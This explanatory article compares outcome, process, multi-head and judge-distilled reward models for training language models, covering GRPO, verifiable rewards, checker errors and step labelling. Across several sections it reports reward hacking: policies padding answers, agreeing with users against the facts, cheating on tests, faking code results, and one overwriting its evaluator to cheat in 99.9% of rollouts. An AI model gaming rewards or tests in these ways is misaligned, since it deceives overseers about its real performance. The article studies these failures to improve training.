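# Choosing a reward model: outcome, process, multi-head or distilled from a judge

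## What a reward model is, and how the four kinds differ

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a new final layer, that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to continue text, produces fluent answers, both good and bad. Developers use the scores in later training to favour the good ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, date this practice in language models to around 2022, when developers began to train reward models on human comparisons between pairs of responses. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

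Teams now choose among four kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to a whole response, and a process reward model (PRM) gives one to each step. A multi-head reward model gives separate scores for several named qualities, such as accuracy and tone. A judge-distilled reward model is a cheap model trained to reproduce the verdicts of a stronger language model, called the judge.

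### From a score to a changed model

The language model being trained is called the policy. Suppose a pupil asks it for help solving 5x − 4 = 2x + 8. During training, the policy answers this prompt several times, and each complete answer is called a rollout. Each rollout receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The process then repeats with new prompts and the slightly changed policy.

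A widely used algorithm for the last step is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model about as large as the policy to predict how well an answer will score, and measures each answer against the prediction. GRPO drops the second model and measures each answer against the others in its group:

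advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy answers the pupil four times and gets x = 4, x = 4/3, x = 12/7 and x = 12. Only the first is right, so a program that compares final answers gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first answer gets the same +1.73 advantage, whatever that token contributed. Two other terms in the objective limit how far one update can move the policy and penalise it for drifting from a reference copy.

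If all four answers had been wrong, or all four right, every advantage would have been zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, a prompt's update is a contrast between its right and wrong answers multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For k right answers out of G, that multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G. It is largest when half the answers are right and zero when the group is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. The loss of updates mostly affects hard prompts. In the training runs behind *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), hard prompts yielded a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts.

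A learned model's scores hardly ever tie exactly, but this only partly solves the problem of silent groups. If four wrong answers score 0.21, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19, the differences could easily be noise, yet dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The largest is not far short of what the one correct answer earned above. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes removing this division, along with a correction for length, because both introduce bias. In the resulting variant, called Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be +0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants on grade-school maths with a one-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard version, a gap no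 bigger than the spread between runs. The model was small and trained for only eighty steps, so this is weak evidence either way.

The training loop needs many scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a run with 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step, over 10,400 steps. That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, each of which needed a reward, so the cost of each score affects which kind of reward model a team can afford.

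Best-of-N selection uses the same scores without training the policy. The system samples N responses to a user's question, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. It repeats this work for every question, and the scores matter only for picking the top response. A reward model good enough for this job may still work poorly for training, because training changes the policy, which then produces responses unlike any the reward model learned from. *DeepSeekMath* tried to address this by retraining the reward model during the run on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

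### Checkers, learned models and reward hacking

The program that compared the pupil's answers with x = 4 was a checker, which decides correctness by rule, without any training. For maths problems, *DeepSeek-R1* has the policy put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule can verify it. For competition code, a compiler runs the response against prepared test cases. A checker takes little compute and is consistent, but somebody must supply the reference answer or the tests, and nobody can do that for a question such as "is this explanation kind to a nervous twelve-year-old?" A learned reward model can score that explanation, as well as answers to new questions that have no answer key, but it makes mistakes.

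Those mistakes become dangerous during training. If a reward model overrates long answers, they earn positive advantages and the policy produces more of them. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues collect examples from many experiments. Policies have padded their responses, agreed with a user's stated opinion even when it contradicted the facts, and filled maths solutions with correct but needless steps. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the update rule reinforces whatever scores well.

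Models can exploit checkers too. The same survey mentions models that cheat on known test cases, and a test suite with gaps will pass bad code. Still, a rule is harder to exploit than a neural network, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives reward hacking as a reason for not using learned reward models in its reasoning training. Best-of-N also carries the risk in a milder form, because the more samples the system draws, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen through a scoring error.

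### What the labels make of the score

Two loss functions account for most learned reward models, and they give the resulting number different meanings.

The first suits preference pairs, in which a labeller has seen two responses to one prompt and marked the better. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, derives it from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a hidden strength p, and response i beats response j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward model's score, and the probability reduces to σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training looks for the weights that make the labellers' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

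loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model scores the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Swapping the two scores raises the loss to 1.70, while adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. A Bradley-Terry score therefore ranks responses to the same prompt but doesn't show whether any of them is good. This isn't a problem for GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes any constant added to all the scores.

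The second loss, binary cross-entropy, needs no pairs. Each response carries a label y, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the model outputs a probability p that the response is correct:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

With cross-entropy loss, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the response was correct and 1.61 if it was not. The prediction is an estimate of the probability that the response is correct, so a team can set a threshold on it. Process reward models commonly use this loss too, applying it at the end of each step with a label for that step. When labellers have given ratings, as they often do for multi-head models, the loss is usually the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, calculated separately for each quality.

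Writers use the term "outcome reward model" loosely. Lambert reserves it for models trained on correct-or-incorrect labels, and notes that training on pairs of right and wrong answers still produces a Bradley-Terry model. Liu and colleagues apply it to any model that scores the complete response, including those trained on preferences. The broader definition is more useful for choosing between kinds of reward model, because correctness-trained and preference-trained models return the same kind of output to the training loop.

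Everything so far has assumed a discriminative model, which reads the response and outputs a number directly. A generative reward model first writes an assessment, and the score is taken from that text. Some designs combine the two by having the model reason in words, then using the probability it assigns to the token "Yes" as the score. Writing an assessment takes time, which adds up over 5.3 million rollouts, but a person can read the assessment and see where it went wrong.

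The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Liu and colleagues gather comparisons of generative and discriminative reward models that started from the same base model, and the generative version did better in every one. In best-of-32 selection on MATH problems from outside the verifiers' training data, for instance, its accuracy was 44.6%, against roughly 39% for the discriminative version. Lambert writes that generative models tend to score lower than existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. These findings are compatible because the comparisons involve selection among samples on reasoning tasks, where working through a solution exposes errors, while Lambert is describing reward-model benchmarks in general. Neither finding shows which type trains a better policy.

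### One solution, scored four ways

The pupil's correct answer deserves a closer look. In full, it reads:

1. Take 2x from both sides: 3x − 4 = 8.
2. Now take 4 from both sides: 3x = 12.
3. Divide both sides by 3: x = 4. You were nearly there!

Every equation is true and the final answer is right, but the instruction in the second line is wrong. The pupil has to add 4, and one who follows the instruction exactly will write 3x − 8 = 4 and get stuck. A checker still gives this response full marks, and it would have earned the +1.73 in the group of four above. The scores that follow are invented to show the form of each output.

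An outcome reward model trained on right and wrong final answers returns a single number, perhaps 0.97, that estimates the probability that the solution is correct. The estimate is good, but it doesn't help the pupil.

A process reward model gives three scores, one for each step, say 0.98, 0.15 and 0.95. The low score identifies the faulty line if the model was trained on labels that marked whether each step was sound. Some process models instead learn how likely a step is to lead to the right answer. Such a model could give the faulty line, 3x = 12, a high score because it leads directly to the right answer. To rank whole solutions, a team must also decide how to combine the three scores into one.

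A multi-head model has a separate head for each quality it scores, and might give a response 4.5 out of five for accuracy, 2.1 for clarity and 4.4 for encouragement. These scores show that the response is unclear, but not which part is unclear. Training needs a single reward, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each head.

The judge-distilled model is trained on assessments written by a strong language model, the judge. The judge reads thousands of responses like this one and might write that the answer is right but the second instruction would mislead a learner, then give the response five out of ten. The smaller model learns from these verdicts. Given the pupil's solution, it returns a score such as 5.2, without an explanation, in a fraction of the time the judge would take. Like the outcome model, it gives one number for the whole response, but it learned from judgments of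 the teaching, whereas the outcome model's training labels were based only on whether the answer matched x = 4.

### Three decisions behind four names

The four names come from three separate decisions, so one reward model can fit more than one of them. A team decides whether to score the whole response (outcome) or each step (process), whether to score one quality or several (multi-head), and who supplies the labels (a judge, if the model is judge-distilled). Any of these models can also be built to write an assessment before scoring.

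*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the source of the preferences, human or AI, separately from the fineness of the score. A working model can be more than one of the four kinds. The helpfulness model in *DeepSeek-R1* is both an outcome model and a judge-distilled one. It gives a single score to the final summary, not the reasoning before it, and it learned from 66,000 preference pairs that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged four times each, with the order of the two responses shuffled to cancel any bias towards the first. BiRM and DuaShepherd, which Liu and colleagues describe, are both process and multi-head models because they score each step with two heads, one for whether the step is correct and one for its chance of leading to the right answer. A single model could also be outcome-level, multi-head and judge-distilled.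 For example, a developer could have a judge rate whole responses for accuracy, clarity and encouragement, then train a small model with three heads on the ratings.

This matters for reading the evidence as well as for building systems. If a study compares a process model trained on judge-made labels with an outcome model trained on human labels, the models differ in two ways, so a win for either doesn't show which difference caused it. It also means that a team seldom has to choose only one kind. The table lists each kind in its simplest form.

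| Kind | Label needed | Output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Correct or incorrect, or a preference between whole responses | One score per response | Training on final results; best-of-N |
| Process | A mark for each step | One score per step | Selecting among worked solutions; guiding a search; locating errors |
| Multi-head | A rating for each named quality | One score per quality | Open-ended responses where a team wants to adjust trade-offs |
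| Judge-distilled | Verdicts from a stronger judge | Usually one score per response | Scoring in bulk where human labels are scarce |

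## The case for rewarding only the outcome

Where a program can check the result, a team can do without a learned reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the team rewards right answers, gives nothing for wrong ones and does not score the reasoning. Defenders of RLVR argue that a rule comparing an answer with a key leaves the policy little to exploit. They also argue that the policy can find methods its trainers would not have thought to reward, because nobody prescribes the steps.

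### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known test of these claims is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained while developing R1. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training a pre-trained model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. DeepSeek scored accuracy by matching answers or running a test suite. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning inside a pair of tags, but no part of the reward scored the reasoning itself.

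Over the run, which used 16 rollouts per question, the policy's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on AIME 2024, an American maths competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several samples raised it to 86.7%. The rollouts also grew longer, and the policy began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although the reward had no term for any of these changes.

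These results show that an outcome reward can be enough, but they don't show that step rewards would have done worse. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pre-training data included a great deal of maths and code, and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have been capable of some of this reasoning. Because the reward didn't constrain how R1-Zero reasoned, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also added learned reward models for open-ended requests.

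DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether outcome or process. It cites reward hacking in large-scale training, the computing power needed to retrain such models, and the complexity that retraining adds to the pipeline.

Other studies partly support the worry about hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one, a process reward model supplied the outcome reward, and accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 71% to 31%. In another, the judge rewarded a stock opening, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". But *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that vulnerability depended on the type of model. The policy learned to exploit a fine-tuned verifier that wrote out its reasoning, while a run with a discriminative verifier showed no hacking. DeepSeek's warning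 is sound, but it doesn't rule out every learned reward model.

### When a checker is not enough

A deployed system that samples 32 answers to a user's new question has no answer key to check them against. A majority vote, which raised R1-Zero's score to 86.7%, works when answers are short enough to match exactly. For longer answers, the system needs a learned outcome reward model to rank the candidates.

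Free-form answers are hard to check even when a reference answer exists. A rule-based checker may not recognise that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same, and Huang and colleagues found that a popular one accepted only 47% of the correct answers to a set of general-science questions. A learned verifier that compares the response with the reference can accept many of the correct answers that the rules reject. For creative writing, which has no single reference, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned score is only a proxy for what people want.

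The third reason to train a model is to give partial credit. A test suite can provide some. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) rewarded each program by the share of its tests that it passed. A proof with one gap has no parts to count in this way, so a model has to estimate how good the proof is.

The labels for a learned ORM usually come from checkers. A team takes problems with known answers, samples several responses to each, and compares every final answer with the key. Matches are labelled 1 and the rest 0, and the model trains on these labels with the cross-entropy loss. The pupil's four answers from earlier, x = 4, 4/3, 12/7 and 12, would become one positive example and three negatives. The labels take little effort to produce because nobody has to read the working.

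Where rules are too rigid, a language model can make the comparison. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label 8,000 maths responses for a test set, and its labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. Any mistakes made at this stage carry over into the reward model's training labels. A correct answer in an odd format is labelled 0, and a lucky guess is labelled 1. The trained model also makes its own mistakes. One maths reward model in Gupta and Joshi's review accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

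### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An outcome reward gives full marks to the solution that told the pupil to "take 4 from both sides". Critics object that this teaches the policy to use bad reasoning whenever it produces the right answer. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a question of definition. If the trainer wants valid reasoning, a right answer from faulty steps is a false positive, a reward for a response that didn't deserve it.

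The usual defence of rewarding only the outcome is that a faulty method may get one problem right by luck, but sound methods earn more reward over thousands of problems. This argument is stronger when answers are hard to guess. A blind guess is right one time in a thousand on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but one time in four on a multiple-choice question with four options.

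The defence fails when a shortcut works every time. In one logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy had to work out a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule produced. Trained models learned to list the labels instead, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A stricter checker closed the gap between reward and real performance without scoring the steps. But this doesn't help the pupil, who reads the working and will copy it.

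### Groups that teach nothing

The second objection is that a right-or-wrong reward often carries no information. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero.

When every answer in a group is wrong, a format reward trains the policy to use the tags but not to solve the equations. Suppose a group has four wrong answers, three of which use the tags correctly, and the format part is worth 1. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives advantages of +0.58 for the three correctly tagged answers and −1.73 for the other.

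If a policy solves a problem with probability s, all G rollouts fail with probability (1 − s)^G. At a success rate of 5%, that happens 66% of the time with eight rollouts and 44% with sixteen. At 1%, all sixteen fail 85% of the time. At zero, adding rollouts doesn't help. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) proves for a simplified model of GRPO that a solution with no initial probability never gains any. Outcome training can make a rare success common, but only if the base model already succeeds occasionally.

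Teams deal with groups of rollouts that all succeed or all fail by choosing problems of medium difficulty, sampling more rollouts, or discarding those groups. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review used a process reward model only when every rollout had failed, which avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward.

Some prompts earn no reward, though, because the checker rejects correct answers, not because the problem is too hard. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule checker's verdicts with labels from language models early in a maths run. The checker found no correct rollout for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% according to the language models' labels.

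The pattern is stronger in software engineering. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of real bugs whose hidden tests determine the reward. Among the tasks that their base model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. Often the test checked for something that the bug report didn't mention. Adding one sentence to one report raised the model's successes on that task from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

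### How often checkers are wrong

The most serious objection is that checkers both reject correct responses (false negatives) and accept wrong ones (false positives). The figures below have different denominators, so they are more useful for showing the direction of the errors than for ranking.

| Checker | Correct work rejected | Wrong work accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checkers, four maths datasets | 14% of correct answers on average | Under 1% of accepted answers are wrong | Huang and colleagues |
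| Rule checker, MATH-500 problems | 10.4% of correct answers | None found | Gupta and Joshi |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 problems | 16.2% of correct answers | 33.6% of wrong answers | Gupta and Joshi |
| Hidden tests, SWE-Gym | 55% of judged tasks reject some correct fix | 26.1% of passing patches are wrong | Zhang and colleagues |

Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of 226,000 maths responses rejected by a rule checker were correct. The checker had usually rejected them because their wording, format or notation differed from the answer key. Test suites err both ways, since they can reject a correct program when a test is too narrow and accept a wrong one when a test is too loose.

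Rad and colleagues work out what random errors do to training. Let FN be the share of correct answers that the checker rejects and FP the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − FN and a wrong one with probability FP, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − FN − FP

In this model, the policy improves when J is above zero, drifts when J is zero and gets worse when J is below zero. On the MATH-500 figures above, the rule checker has a J of 0.90 and the language model has a J of 0.50. Both would improve a policy, but the language model would do so more slowly, which can leave the final policy worse if the training budget is limited.

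The experiments by Plesner and colleagues fit this. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and inverted every test result in randomly chosen groups of rollouts. With 20% of groups inverted, the policy finished within one percentage point of clean training, and with 30%, about two points below. The uncertainty is wider than those gaps. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 better. Inverting single rollouts seemed to do more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best validation score was 0.864, against 0.900 without noise, though that figure comes from only two runs.

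Real errors are seldom random. A wrong entry in an answer key is wrong every time the policy is trained on that question. An earlier study had reported that a policy trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5% of one trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked that study's data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. With those answers removed, accuracy on MATH-500 was nine points lower than with training on clean data, and no better than with rewarding format alone. They also corrected a set of 600 human-written examples for a task that turns questions into database queries, where 62% of the examples contained errors. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by between 5% and 12%.

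Nearly all of this evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use Qwen. One Qwen maths model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true ones, whereas models from two other families gained little or got worse. Improvements in Qwen policies trained on noisy rewards may therefore not carry over to other models.

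### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The pattern of a checker's errors can matter more than their rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums and planted faults in an otherwise perfect checker. When it rejected correct answers in a common format, the policy switched format and caught up. When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", one policy stalled at 64% accuracy, against 86% with a clean checker. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy learned to write code it couldn't run and then make up the result. Such a collapse can begin from a very low rate of false positives, so an audit before training might have passed the checker.

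This favours answer checkers, which usually err by rejecting correct answers. It is more worrying for code, where weak tests can accept wrong programs and the evidence on how much this harms training conflicts. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped suddenly midway through a run after the team mixed in problems with weak tests. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught a quarter of the false positives in their data and saw no detectable change in the trained policy. Perhaps the weak tests in the first case had a gap that the policy could exploit repeatedly, while the errors in the second were too scattered to exploit.

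Fixing false negatives has improved results more reliably. Zhang and colleagues raised scores on two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points by removing or repairing tasks that rejected correct fixes, while keeping the training sets equal in size and difficulty. Simply dropping the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain, because those tasks had hardly affected training, whereas the flawed tasks that it sometimes solved had. In maths, Huang and colleagues raised scores by 2.3 points by using a small language model to review the rule checker's rejections, which added about 26% to training time.

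### Where the case is strongest

Competition maths with whole-number answers is close to ideal for rewarding only the outcome. The reference answer is short, guessing almost never works, and the checker's rare mistakes slow training without reinforcing a bad habit. The base model must also solve some of the problems some of the time, and the user must care more about the answer than the working.

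Code can meet these conditions with more effort. The tests have to accept correct solutions other than the reference one, somebody has to inspect a sample of what passes, and the policy must not be able to edit the tests. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy that could overwrite its evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs, at the end of training as well as the start.

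## The case for scoring each step

Even a perfect answer checker would give full marks to the solution that told the pupil to "take 4 from both sides". A process reward model (PRM) can give that line a low score without penalizing the other two. Locating the error helps the pupil, and it also helps training, because GRPO with an outcome reward gives every token in a response the same advantage. Training on a wrong answer therefore makes its sound steps less likely along with the faulty one.

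Step scores can also supply a signal when no rollout reaches the right answer. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on every rollout for 46% of the prompts in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and for 83% of those in a harder collection. Some of those failed attempts probably contain several good steps and one slip, but an answer checker scores every failed attempt zero.

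The remaining argument is about the reasoning itself. Some researchers think that training models to reason in ways people endorse makes them safer.

### The founding experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error (the share of problems the model got wrong) and trace error (the share of correctly answered problems whose working contained at least one wrong step). Human annotators had to read the working to measure trace error.

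Annotators also supplied the training labels for the PRM. They compared each solution with a reference and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. The team dropped about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

Supervising the process made little difference to final answers. A policy trained only on whether its answers were right had a final-answer error rate of 23.5%, against 22.3% for one trained to imitate worked solutions written by people. The gap was wider for trace errors, which are mistakes in the working, at 19.8% for the answer-trained policy and 11.4% for the imitation-trained one. In one solution, the answer-trained policy correctly concluded that a man needs 12 face masks for two days, but its working claimed that "there are 2 days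 in a day".

The comparison between reward models was much closer. When an ORM chose among 96 samples from the imitation-trained policy, final-answer error was 14.8% and trace error was 4.4%. With a PRM, they were 14.1% and 3.5%. The trace-error gap is well within the disagreement between annotators. Training the policy against either model also gave nearly the same result.

The likely reason is that the ORM had learned to check steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a bad step is easier for the model than working out the answer again. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. The two models were also not fully independent, because there were too few step labels to train the PRM from scratch and it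 started from the ORM's weights.

The following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. People marked the steps of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions reached a wrong answer but had been rated highly by the team's best PRM so far. Each of these had to contain a step that the PRM had misjudged, so labeling it was more useful than labeling an obvious failure. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

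In the main test, the policy wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from science and maths exams too recent to be in the model's pre-training data, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

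This wasn't a fair test of the labels, as Lightman and colleagues point out. The ORM had trained on a different and much larger set of solutions, and the PRM on ones chosen to fool it. They therefore ran a controlled version with small models, using their large PRM in place of human labellers. Every small model saw the same solutions, with one of three kinds of label:

- the large PRM's mark for each step, up to the first error
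- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which was "correct" only if it accepted every step
- a match between the final answer and the key.

Training on step marks gave the best results at every dataset size, and training on the PRM's overall verdict beat training on answer matching. It is less clear which of these two outcome labels is the fairer baseline. Answer matching is the simplest form of outcome supervision, but it rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues suspect that MATH exaggerates this weakness. They prefer the PRM's verdict as the baseline but leave the choice to readers. Step marks do better than either baseline, though by different margins. However, the step marks came from a model that was itself trained on step marks, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human labels.

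Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier near-tie to scale. In their curves, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the 2022 study had only 1,560 labelled solutions. But they tested the PRM only for selecting solutions and never trained a policy against it, so the 78.2% is not evidence that step scores make a better training reward.

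### Where step labels come from

A person can label a step by reading it, and would probably mark the pupil's second line wrong because the instruction is wrong. But reading hundreds of thousands of steps is slow, and much of the later work is on ways to avoid it.

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labelling of each step with sampling, a method known as Monte Carlo labelling. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times from there, and checked the eight answers against the answer key. The step's soft label is the share of completions that were right, and its hard label is 1 if any of them was. If three of the eight are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

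Labelling a 16-step solution this way takes 128 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) proposes a binary search for the first error instead. The search starts from the middle step. If any completion from there succeeds, the error must be in the second half, and if none does, it is probably in the first. The search then repeats within that half. A 16-step solution needs four rounds, for a total of 32 completions.

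These labels measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, so the pupil's misleading second line would get a high label. A sound step can also get a hard label of 0. If the completing model succeeds from that step only 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of cases.

The third source is a judge, a strong language model that grades each step. A judge can flag a bad instruction even when the equation beside it is true, but the PRM also learns the judge's mistakes. Teams also mix sources. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one pipeline that uses human labels only when the automatic signals are uncertain, and another that takes its labels from formal proof tools.

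How well a PRM finds errors depends heavily on where its labels come from. In ProcessBench, a PRM must find the first wrong step in a worked solution or confirm that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists ProcessBench scores, out of 100, for many PRMs. Of two with the same seven-billion-parameter base, the one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels scored 28.9. A PRM of the same size trained on a stronger model's labels scored 74.3, though its base and data may account for some of that. A newer method that filters out noisy Monte Carlo labels scored 61.7, but with a more recent base model.

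Even rough labels can be useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO, once with a learned ORM's score at the end of each response and once with a PRM's score after every step. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 81.8% with the ORM and 84.1% with the PRM. On MATH it rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with the ORM and 33.0% with the PRM. Both reward models had learned from the same pool of sampled solutions, so this is a fairer comparison than most. But because the outcome reward came from a learned model, the result doesn't show that the PRM would have beaten a checker.

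### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N selection needs a single number for each solution. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and another has 0.7 for each of its four steps.

| Rule | One weak step | 0.7 throughout | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.70 | One weak step |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.7 throughout |
| Product | 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.7 throughout, narrowly |

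Averaging the step scores lets three good steps make up for a bad one. That is a poor rule for a proof, where one false step can ruin the result. Taking the minimum counts only the weakest step, so a solution with one doubtful step can tie with one that has five.

The product of the step scores has the clearest meaning. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But it favours short solutions. Twenty steps at 0.97 multiply to 0.54, less than the 0.57 from four steps at 0.87.

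Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, while Wang and colleagues took the minimum. The choice may matter less than the example suggests. When Lightman and colleagues tried both on MATH, the product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%. The choice should matter more for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, because if each score already estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times.

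### Rewarding progress

When used as a reward, a Monte Carlo score also mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it, which is a drawback. Suppose a search can continue only one of two partial solutions. The latest step in the first lowered its chance of success from 60% to 55%, while the latest step in the second raised its chance from 30% to 50%. Ranking by the current chance keeps the first, even though its latest step did harm.

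Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, propose scoring the change instead:

progress of a step = chance of success after it − chance of success before it

The two steps then score −0.05 and +0.20. Setlur and colleagues multiply each step's score by a weight and add it to the outcome reward, so the policy still gets the most reward by answering correctly.

The hard part is deciding whose chance of success to measure. Measuring the policy's own isn't useful, because standard reinforcement learning already credits each step, on average, with the change it makes to the policy's expected reward. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover. A prover can't distinguish good steps from bad ones if it is so weak that it fails after either, or so strong that it succeeds after either.

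One way to build a suitable prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If the policy's chance of success is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance from 5% to 20%. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 19% to 59%, which is a clear signal. With K = 100, it rises only from 99.4% to nearly 100%, so the step gets almost no credit.

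In experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, training with progress rewards gave more than 6% higher accuracy than training with an outcome reward model alone, and needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Setlur and colleagues put the gain from earlier automatically labelled process reward models at only 1–2%.

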